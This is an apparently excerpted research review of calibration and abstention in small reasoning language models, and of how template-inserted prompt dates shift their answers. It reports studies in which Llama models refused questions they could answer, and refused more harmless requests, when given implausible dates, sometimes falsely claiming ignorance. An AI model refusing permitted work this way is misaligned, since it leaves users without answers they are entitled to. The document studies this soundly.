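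ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The model got 75 percent of the answers it gave with 90 percent confidence right, a gap of 15 points, and 50 percent of the answers it gave with 60 percent confidence, a gap of 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the six answers gives an ECE of (4/6 × 0.15) + (2/6 × 0.10), or about 0.13.

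The Brier score treats each answer separately. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The squared errors in the table add up to 1.36, which gives a Brier score of about 0.23. Lower is better for both measures.

A user also needs to know which answers to trust, so the model should give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination and is measured with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, four correct and two wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer has higher confidence in three pairs, equal confidence in four and lower confidence in one,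 the AUROC is (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 8, or about 0.63. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

A model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the model had stated 67 percent for all six answers, its ECE would be almost zero, because it got four of the six right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would not help anyone find the errors. If it had stated 98 percent for each correct answer and 92 percent for each wrong one, its AUROC would be 1. A program could reject every answer below 95 percent, but a person who saw "92%" next to a wrong answer would have little reason to doubt it.

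### The strongest evidence for reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reasoning helps. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and four sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. For each answer, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10 percent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 percent). The paper reports that the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

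Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models' stated confidence is more reliable. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57 percent of questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4. GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The count of 33 needs some caution because the main results give identical figures in every column for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and for QwQ, a different model. This is probably a copying error. A separate run, in which the models chose a phrase without seeing its numerical range, gives distinct figures for Qwen3-32B. In that run, switching reasoning on cut its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, while its accuracy rose by less than 3 points on each. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, even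 with reasoning mode off, so these figures compare long reasoning traces with short ones, not with direct answering.

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a reasoning trace matter. They had GPT-4.1 remove particular kinds of text from the traces of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then asked the DeepSeek model for its answer and confidence again.

| Trace the model received | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
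|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the discarded alternatives worsened calibration the most. Given only the steps that supported its final answer, the model was about as overconfident as with no trace, although its accuracy hardly changed. Removing explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. When GPT-4.1 removed the hedges, the model stated a confidence of either 95 or 65 percent on almost every TriviaQA question. It became more overconfident, but the AUROC rose because the two levels separated right from wrong answers well.

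The edits show that a model's stated confidence depends on the text in its trace. When a model considers Solon before settling on Cleisthenes, for example, its trace contains evidence that the question had more than one plausible answer. But the edits changed what the model had written, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how confidence forms during ordinary reasoning.

The reasoning trace also seems to matter more than the training. When the researchers put three examples of long reasoning in GLM-4's prompt, its ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126 without any change to its weights.

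Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison at several sizes and found that the advantage of reasoning models shrank as the models got smaller. The smaller reasoning models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also gave less finely graded confidence estimates than larger related models such as DeepSeek-R1.

The advantage also depends on how researchers ask for confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of one of the ten levels, reasoning no longer clearly lowered ECE on NonambigQA. Qwen3-32B's ECE was 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.380 with it on, and GLM-Z1's was higher than GLM-4's (0.306 against 0.217). AUROC still rose in all four pairs. Reasoning therefore improved the ranking of answers more reliably than it corrected the overall level of confidence.

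### Overconfidence and longer reasoning

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an instruct model and still be poorly calibrated. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, the only small model of the four, in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. These models often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers. The study didn't include matching non-reasoning models, so its finding is compatible with that of Yoon and colleagues.

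They also ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which contains obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only a little, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. Extra reasoning improved calibration when it produced more correct answers and worsened it when the model didn't know the relevant fact.

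The clearest evidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the model's average stated confidence. Between low and high effort, it rose by 2 points in Claude and by 7 in o3-mini, so longer reasoning made o3-mini more confident in its wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues then gave each model's finished trace to a fresh copy of that model and asked it to look for flaws before stating its confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude's worse. How a model uses extra reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Yoon and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from prolonging a trace by adding "Wait" to the end.

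Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reach a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They had models guess the confidence labels that scientists had attached to statements in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6 percent to 21.3 percent. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0 percent with a small budget, fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and returned to its starting level of 41.7 percent at the maximum budget.

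This task measures how well a model predicts experts' confidence in a claim. A model could overestimate how sure climate scientists are and still judge its own answers well. The result shows that longer reasoning can raise these estimates, but it is only weak evidence of whether a model's confidence in its own answers is accurate.

### Small reasoning models on factual questions

Zeng and colleagues report the fullest results for small models. They compared three models with 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, DeepSeek's distilled model, and DeepCoder-14B, which other developers made by training the distilled model further with reinforcement learning on programming problems. They prompted every model to reason before stating an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Since the instruct model also wrote some reasoning, the comparison mainly concerns the effect of training.

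| Test | Accuracy: instruct | Accuracy: distilled | Accuracy: DeepCoder | ECE: instruct | ECE: distilled | ECE: DeepCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.3% | 46.7% | 57.7% | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 35.8% | 54.0% | 56.1% | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.225 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 29.3% | 40.7% | 41.4% | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.378 |
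| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 38.0% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| FreshQA (facts, some recent) | 38.3% | 32.2% | 32.7% | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |

On the four reasoning tests, both reasoning models were more accurate and much better calibrated. Discrimination also improved. On the logic puzzles, AUROC rose from 0.489, no better than chance, to 0.766 in the distilled model. DeepCoder was better calibrated than the distilled model on every test, although its extra training covered only programming.

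On the two factual tests, the reasoning models were slightly less accurate than the instruct model and more overconfident. They also left far fewer questions unattempted. DeepCoder left 103 unattempted across both tests, almost the same number as the distilled model and less than a tenth of the instruct model's total.

The drop in unattempted questions could itself have raised the ECE, because Zeng and colleagues calculate it only from the questions a model attempts, and a model that attempts questions another one skips faces a harder test. To check for this, they compared ECE on the questions that all three models attempted. It was 0.598 for the instruct model and 0.692 for the distilled model, so harder questions don't account for the whole difference.

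The distilled model was right on 2.4 percent of the questions that it attempted and the instruct model declined. Its ECE of 0.718 on these questions implies an average stated confidence of about 74 percent, assuming it was overconfident at every level. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for the questions that all the models attempted. The distilled model was therefore slightly less confident on the questions that the instruct model declined, but its confidence was still far too high to warn a user that its answers were likely to be wrong.

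The distilled 14B model might have declined so few questions because DeepSeek did not build it from the instruct model. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested two larger reasoning models whose developers did start from instruct versions. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted, against 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The distilled Llama 70B left 78, against 1,107 for its instruct counterpart. Because both larger models also declined far fewer questions, that explanation is less likely for the 14B model.

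Asking for confidence in a second round, after the model had answered, lowered the instruct model's expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA from 0.625 to 0.515 but raised the distilled model's from 0.719 to 0.738. On FreshQA, it lowered ECE for both models.

Zeng and colleagues' factual results seem to contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Both groups compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the same distilled 32B model. Yoon and colleagues found that the distilled model's ECE was lower on both factual sets. Zeng and colleagues found it higher on both, at 0.702 against 0.623 on SimpleQA and 0.483 against 0.438 on FreshQA.

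Differences in question difficulty and in how the model was asked for its confidence probably explain much of this. The distilled model answered 73 percent of TriviaQA correctly but only 7 percent of SimpleQA, and a model that rarely states less than 55 percent confidence will look far worse calibrated on the harder set. Zeng and colleagues also asked for a plain percentage. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number, the distilled model lost its advantage in ECE on NonambigQA.

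The effect of reasoning also depended on the task in a larger pair of models. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Qwen3-80B models graded students' work and stated their confidence in each grade. The reasoning version had a lower ECE than the instruct version on chemistry answers (0.142 against 0.197) but a higher one on two sets of short answers (0.161 against 0.126, and 0.198 against 0.132).

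### How much of the gain is only accuracy?

A model can improve its ECE without changing its confidence at all. If it states the same confidence q for every answer and gets a smaller share a of them right, then:

ECE = q − a

Every additional correct answer lowers the result. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, and adjusted for this in two ways. They reweighted the answers so that both modes had the same accuracy, and they separately compared the modes only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. For stated confidence, the ranking of the two modes reversed in 60 percent of comparisons after reweighting and in 50 percent on the matched questions.

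Those percentages pool Qwen3-8B with models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the ranking reversed in the small model. The adjustment also addresses a narrower question than most users have. If reasoning turns a model's wrong answers into right ones while its stated confidence stays the same, that confidence has become more trustworthy, even though it is no more sensitive to gaps in the model's knowledge.

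A small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked the model 47 trick questions, with instructions that ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. From the first of these instructions to the last, accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent, while average confidence rose from about 95 to 98 percent. The gap between them shrank from 49 to 25 points entirely because the model made fewer mistakes.

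The evidence is weak, because only 42 percent of the study's responses were usable, and uncertain responses may have been the most likely to drop out. The paper argues that reasoning can worsen overconfidence, but its figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That is mathematically impossible, so only the accuracies and gaps are usable.

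Other ways of measuring confidence can give different results. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images, including Gemma3-4B and InternVL3-9B. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the probability a model assigned to its answer, but it improved the calibration of agreement across repeated responses in all 16 comparisons. For Gemma3-4B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the expected calibration error rose from 0.397 to 0.513 for answer probability and fell from 0.521 to 0.268 for agreement.

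A likely reason is that once a reasoning trace ends with "so the answer is 12", the model will almost certainly answer "12", however weak the argument was. Repeated responses each start from the question, so they can reach different answers and reveal uncertainty that a single trace doesn't show.

### Better calibration without more abstention

Suppose a small model answers 100 questions with reasoning off, then again with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it states 80 percent confidence on every question and gets 30 right. With reasoning on, it states 85 percent on every question and gets 60 right.

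| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 40 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 85% |
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 |

With reasoning, the expected calibration error (ECE) halves, but the model still answers every question. Its stated confidence rises, and is slightly higher for each of the 40 remaining errors. A program that rejected answers below 75 percent confidence would accept every answer, whether or not the model reasoned first.

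Calibration scores that ignore unattempted questions can penalise a model for admitting ignorance. Suppose another model states 20 percent confidence on 50 hard questions and gets 20 percent right, then states 90 percent on 50 easier ones and gets 80 percent right. Its ECE is 0.05. If it abstained on all the hard questions, it would avoid 40 wrong answers, but its ECE would rise to 0.10.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, while abstention depends on how the model uses that confidence. A well-calibrated model may answer at 20 percent confidence because its training rewarded guessing, and an overconfident model may still abstain often if it answers only when its confidence is very high. Training can reward accurate confidence directly, but that is separate from teaching a model to reason.

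### Does confidence drive abstention?

Better calibration can make a model readier to admit ignorance only if confidence influences abstention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that it does, at least in larger models. They studied GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, and models of 27, 80 and 671 billion parameters. The models answered with a single number, without a reasoning mode.

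The researchers first gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, with no option to abstain, and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They rescaled these probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions with an added option to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions and got 69.1 percent of the rest right, compared with its original score of 63.7 percent on all the questions. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than question difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 percent.

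Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence responses. Their method was otherwise similar to the one Itai and colleagues used to steer Qwen3-4B. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0 percent when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

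One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction they found may therefore partly encode the tendency to abstain. If so, pushing the model along that direction would change how often it abstains, whether or not confidence was the cause.

Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability.

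The models abstained on between 27 and 82 percent of the questions. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 percent. Even an explicit rule didn't remove these differences. When told to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. With 80 percent confidence and a threshold of about 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the rule called for an answer.

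Reasoning could therefore change how often a model abstains by changing its confidence, the minimum confidence at which it answers, or both. The procedure used by Kumaran and colleagues could separate these effects in a small model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Researchers would record the model's confidence without an option to abstain, then add the option, and run both steps with reasoning on and with it off. If the model abstained less often with reasoning on than with it off at the same level of confidence, better calibration alone would not restore the lost admissions of ignorance.

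## What does a date in the prompt do to a small model's answers and refusals?

Replacing one plausible date with another changes some of a small model's answers, but usually only about as many as a minor technical change would. Implausible dates can have a much larger effect. They made two Llama models decline questions that the models otherwise answered correctly, sometimes with a reference to their knowledge cutoff. Both effects matter for research on abstention, because software often adds the date to the prompt without the researcher's knowledge.

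### How the date gets into the prompt

A model has no clock, so software has to supply the date, and many chat templates do this automatically. On July 14, 2026, the template for Llama 3.2 3B would place two lines near the start of the prompt, "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" followed by "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026". An example Meta published for Llama 3.1 has the same two lines, with a date in July 2024.

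The first line never changes. The Llama 3.2 template on Hugging Face fills in the second with a date from the developer if there is one, and otherwise with the date from the computer's clock. If the software can't read the clock, the template writes "26 Jul 2024", whatever the real date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that date in the logs of a public leaderboard that had tested Llama 3.2 3B in September 2024.

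A developer may not notice any of this because the template adds the lines above the developer's instructions. The user chrisjcundy asked in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* how to switch off the date because it made a model's output depend on the day. Zahran and colleagues examined 16 published papers that used models with such templates, and none reported the date that appeared in its prompts, although 13 named the graphics processor.

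Qwen3, the model family used in most comparisons of reasoning with direct answering, has no date in its template, but a company that hosts the model can still add one. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 gave the correct day when asked for the date through a service called OpenRouter, with no instructions and no internet access.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

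The cutoff line can be misleading even when the date below it is right. A model's effective cutoff, the point after which it knows little, may come much earlier than the stated cutoff its developer announces.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. They prompted each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then ordered the scores by event date and used a program to find where the average dropped abruptly.

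| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured drop in knowledge | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b (not small) | July 2024 | September 2021 | July 2023 | 28% |

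The gaps have several possible causes. Developers train models in phases, and the later phases may add only a little recent material. Recent copies of the web also contain many old pages. Size seems to matter too, since Llama 3.1 70B has the same stated cutoff as the 8B model but retained some information about events up to September 2023. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff may also contain more information than its answers show.

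Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models decline fewer questions about the period after their training cutoff and are therefore more likely to invent recent events. In Gemma 3, the 4B model did decline fewer of these questions than the 27B model (13 against 46 percent). But Llama 3.1 8B declined almost as many as the 70B version (81 against 86 percent), so the pattern doesn't hold in every family.

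A model's stated cutoff can also be too early. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers announce cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. They asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. The model may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit, but a one-month change in the cutoff line was still enough to make it answer.

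### Replacing one plausible date with another

Zahran and colleagues measured how a date in the prompt affects models' answers to questions that don't depend on the date. Four of their six models are small: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B and Granite-3.3-8B. The other two, Mistral-Small-24B and gpt-oss-20B, are larger. Each model answered 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered grade-school mathematics, instruction following, programming, and multiple-choice questions in four subjects.

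The models always output the most probable next token, and a second run with the same date reproduced every response exactly. Any difference between responses under two dates therefore came from the date. The researchers used nine dates from 2024 to 2026 and compared every pair. In the median combination of model and benchmark, the answers to 6.6 percent of the questions switched between right and wrong. The highest figure was 23.7 percent.

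Total scores hide most of this, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points.

One problem was to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With February 10, 2025 in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B calculated that 1² + 1 = 2 and wrongly concluded that there was no solution. With February 12, it reduced the 2 to 0 and answered correctly.

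Moving the date by one day switched a median 4.3 percent of the questions. For comparison, the researchers kept the date fixed and reduced the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, from 32 to 8, which switched a median 4.2 percent. Batch size doesn't change the questions, but it affects how the computer rounds numbers, which can reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens. The table gives each model's average over the four benchmarks.

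| Model | Two plausible dates | Consecutive days | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

In the four non-Llama models, the date seems to act much like any other small disturbance, since two dates months apart switched about as many answers as two consecutive days. In the Llama models, however, dates further apart switched almost twice as many answers as consecutive days, and more than changing the batch size did. These models' output depended mostly on the month, with January dates changing Llama-3.2-3B's output the most.

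Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar difference in Llama 3.1 8B when they tried every date in 2024 on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.78 percent of the mean when they changed the date, compared with 0.61 percent when they changed the batch size. Rewording the system prompt, which contains the date, also gave 0.78 percent. No date consistently raised or lowered the accuracy of any of their nine models across benchmarks.

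The model was unsure of most of the answers that changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the chosen answer was 84 percent on questions where the answer never changed and 42 percent on the others. In Qwen3 4B, the figures were 99 and 67 percent. On uncertain questions like these, a small change might also affect whether a model answers or abstains. But neither study included unanswerable questions, so the effect of a plausible date on the correct abstention rate is unknown.

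Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied more from date to date when it worked through each question step by step than when it answered directly. They had expected reasoning to make the model rely less on the date. They attribute the result to the date changing a few early words, which each later word builds on.

Some of the extra variation in the step-by-step answers may come from random token choices and not from the reasoning. For direct answers, the researchers took the most probable option. For step-by-step answers, they let the model choose tokens partly at random, with the same random seed each time. Under that procedure, a small change in probabilities can change a token even when no two options are nearly tied.

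### Implausible dates and false admissions of ignorance

Zahran and colleagues then looked for the dates that do the most damage. A program searched about 3.7 million dates, from the year 0 to 9999, for those that changed a model's output most. They measured these dates' effect on questions that the search hadn't used.

Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a date in 1941, and 20.8 points on instruction following when the date was in 1963. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.1 points on mathematics when the date was in 1342, and 36.5 points on multiple-choice questions when it was in 3846.

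Most of the loss came from refusals. With dates in 1963, 41 of Llama-3.2-3B's responses on two of the benchmarks went from right to wrong, and the researchers read them all. The model refused in 25, gave a wrong answer in 10, and in 6 broke one of the user's instructions by complaining about the date. For instance, one user asked for a text without commas, and the model began with a remark about the date that contained several commas. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers instead searched for typical refusal phrases and found them in 33 of the 36 answers that went wrong when the date was in the year 3846.

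A further test suggests that Llama-3.2-3B still had the knowledge. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer letters of the multiple-choice questions, instead of having it write a response. The loss with the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 to 5.2 points.

Six of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. In one, the model wrote that its knowledge had "stopped in 1963", apparently taking the prompt date for its cutoff. Such responses are false admissions of ignorance, because the model had answered the same questions correctly under another date. The other 19 were mostly generic, such as "I can't help with that." In these the model didn't claim to lack knowledge, so they are weaker evidence that the date changed its estimate of what it knows.

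The date may instead have made the models more likely to refuse in general. On 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama-3.2-3B refused 6 percent with a 2026 date and 18 to 22 percent with dates in 1963 and 1941. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy had not dropped significantly, but its refusal rate on these requests rose from 12 to 24 percent with the 1941 date.

Few users will encounter these dates. A computer with a faulty clock is more likely to report January 1, 1970 or January 1, 2000, and neither did more harm than a randomly chosen date. For dates between 2024 and 2026, the largest loss the researchers found in either Llama model was 6.2 points, which could be due to chance.

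### Changing the cutoff line

A prompt that gives the date as 1941 and the knowledge cutoff as December 2023 contradicts itself, since a model can't have learned about events that haven't happened yet. If this contradiction causes the refusals, removing it should restore the answers. Zahran and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by changing the cutoff line but not the date.

| Cutoff line | Loss on multiple-choice questions, 1941 date | Loss on instruction following, 1963 date |
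|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Deleted | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 put it before the prompt date and removed most of the loss, as expected. But with a cutoff of 3000, the contradiction remained and the loss fell by 61 percent on one benchmark and 40 percent on the other. The wording of the cutoff line therefore affects how often the model refuses, but not only through the order of the two dates. Each benchmark has 96 questions, so one question changes a score by about a percentage point, and the smaller differences in the table are not reliable evidence of an effect.

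Other results also count against a simple explanation. The year 3846, which comes after the cutoff, lowered scores the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the exact day mattered more than the year: January 17, 3846 lowered its multiple-choice score by 36.5 points, while July 14 of the same year didn't lower it at all. Llama-3.2-3B was more consistent on instruction following, where most years from 1800 to 1990 lowered its score.

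The other four models also have a cutoff line in their templates, but none of them lost accuracy through refusals. Something in the Llama models' training probably makes the combination harmful, but nobody has identified it. If a model compared the two dates to infer what it knows, its refusals should depend on the gap between the dates, but in Llama-3.1-8B they depended more on the exact string of characters.

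### The two reasoning models

SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20B were the only models in the study that wrote a reasoning trace before answering, and they had the highest rates of switched answers between two plausible dates, at 15.9 and 9.5 percent. SmolLM3's answers seem to be unstable under any small change, because 16.4 percent of them switched in the batch-size test, where the date stayed the same. Its high rate between dates may therefore not mean that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to the date.

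Long traces could be the reason. In one programming problem about colliding cars, SmolLM3 described "a straight road" under one date and an "infinitely long road" under another. It wrote a working program after the first trace, but the second trace never ended, so it produced no program.

Unfinished responses were also the main problem for gpt-oss-20B. With a prompt date of December 31, 2016, it lost 15.6 points on instruction following, although the loss wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. The share of its responses that never reached a final answer rose from 29 to 46 percent. Of the 23 responses that were no longer correct, 19 were unfinished and 4 gave wrong answers. The researchers' limit of 4,096 tokens probably didn't cause this, since quadrupling it at the original date changed accuracy by at most about 3 points. Many of the responses repeated the same text.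 Unfinished responses give the user no answer, but they aren't abstentions.

These results compare different models, so they can't show how turning on reasoning would change a given model's sensitivity to the date. Zahran and colleagues also scored only final answers, so they don't report whether the reasoning traces contained objections to the date.

### Stating the year and writing as if it were true

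A model that gives the right date when asked may not use it elsewhere. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this with two tasks in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* In the first, they asked for the year directly, with ten questions such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers to get the model's stated year.

The second task uses verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2090 there" with "will". The researchers tried successive years and compared the probability of the past-tense verbs with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year in which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied present.

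They then tested OLMo2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on examples with the current year in the system prompt. They told it that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7 percent. A version without this fine-tuning scored 50.7 and 1.4 percent. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, for example, the fine-tuned model answered "2041" but stopped using the past tense at 2024, as if most of the years in between were still to come.

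The 1.7 percent figure probably overstates the problem for everyday use, because most of the 351 years are far from the present. The implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so it couldn't match a prompt date of 1900 or 2250. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the tense matched that year exactly.

Other small models gave mixed results on the same test.

| Model | Stated year correct | Verb tense correct |
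|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |

The two Qwen3.5 models that always stated the year correctly almost never changed their tense to match. Gemma 3 4B got the tense right more often than the year. The prompt date can therefore affect one behaviour without the other, and which one it affects more varies between models.

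van Adrichem and colleagues trace the difference to training. A model learns which tense goes with which year from the huge body of text in its first stage of training. It learns to give a consistent answer about the current year only later, from example conversations. When the researchers edited OLMo2-1B's weights to change its stated year, the tense stayed roughly where it was, and edits aimed at the tense left the stated year almost unchanged.

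Because the tense comes from the early training data, it also gives an estimate of a model's cutoff. Across 13 models, the estimates differed from the developers' dates by an average of 0.85 years. When the test included months, it gave April 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B. That is eight months before the stated cutoff but only a month after the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured with news questions, so the stated cutoff may be the less accurate guide. The method can fail badly, though, and gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B.

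In a separate test without a date in the prompt, the researchers asked OLMo2 models for the latest holders of 18 titles, such as Nobel Peace Prize winner. Before fine-tuning, the models never declined, and 81 percent of their answers named an earlier holder. After fine-tuning, they declined 54 percent of the time and gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff 25 percent of the time. The two versions received differently worded prompts, which may explain part of the change. Even the answers counted as current would often be out of date for someone asking in 2026.

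Adding today's date to the prompt doesn't necessarily stop a model from giving outdated answers. In *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, most models still gave mainly outdated answers when the system prompt contained the date and reasoning was off.

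## Does reasoning help a model draw the right conclusion from the date?

Reasoning helps some large models use a date, mainly when the question states the time it is about. No one seems to have tested whether it helps a small model conclude from the date that it may not know something. The closest evidence concerns outdated answers from larger models, prompts that tell a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier, and reasoning traces in which a model disputes the date.

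### From the date to an admission of ignorance

Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023 and its prompt gives the date as December 5, 2026. A user asks which province Thuận Giao, a ward in southern Vietnam, belongs to. The model learned in training that the answer is Bình Dương. That was correct until July 1, 2025, when Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The date should lead the model through four steps:

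1. Today is December 5, 2026.
2. My training data ends in December 2023.
3. Provincial borders may have changed in the three years between.
4. So I should say that my answer dates from 2023 and may be wrong now.

The model can reason this way without knowing about the merger, but it needs the date, because nothing else points to a gap in its knowledge. A model asked about copper horse armor may at least find no record of the item, but in the merger case it recalls a familiar answer that used to be right.

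Each step can fail. The first can fail because the prompt contains no date, or because the model repeats the date correctly but still writes as if it were an earlier year, as van Adrichem and colleagues found.

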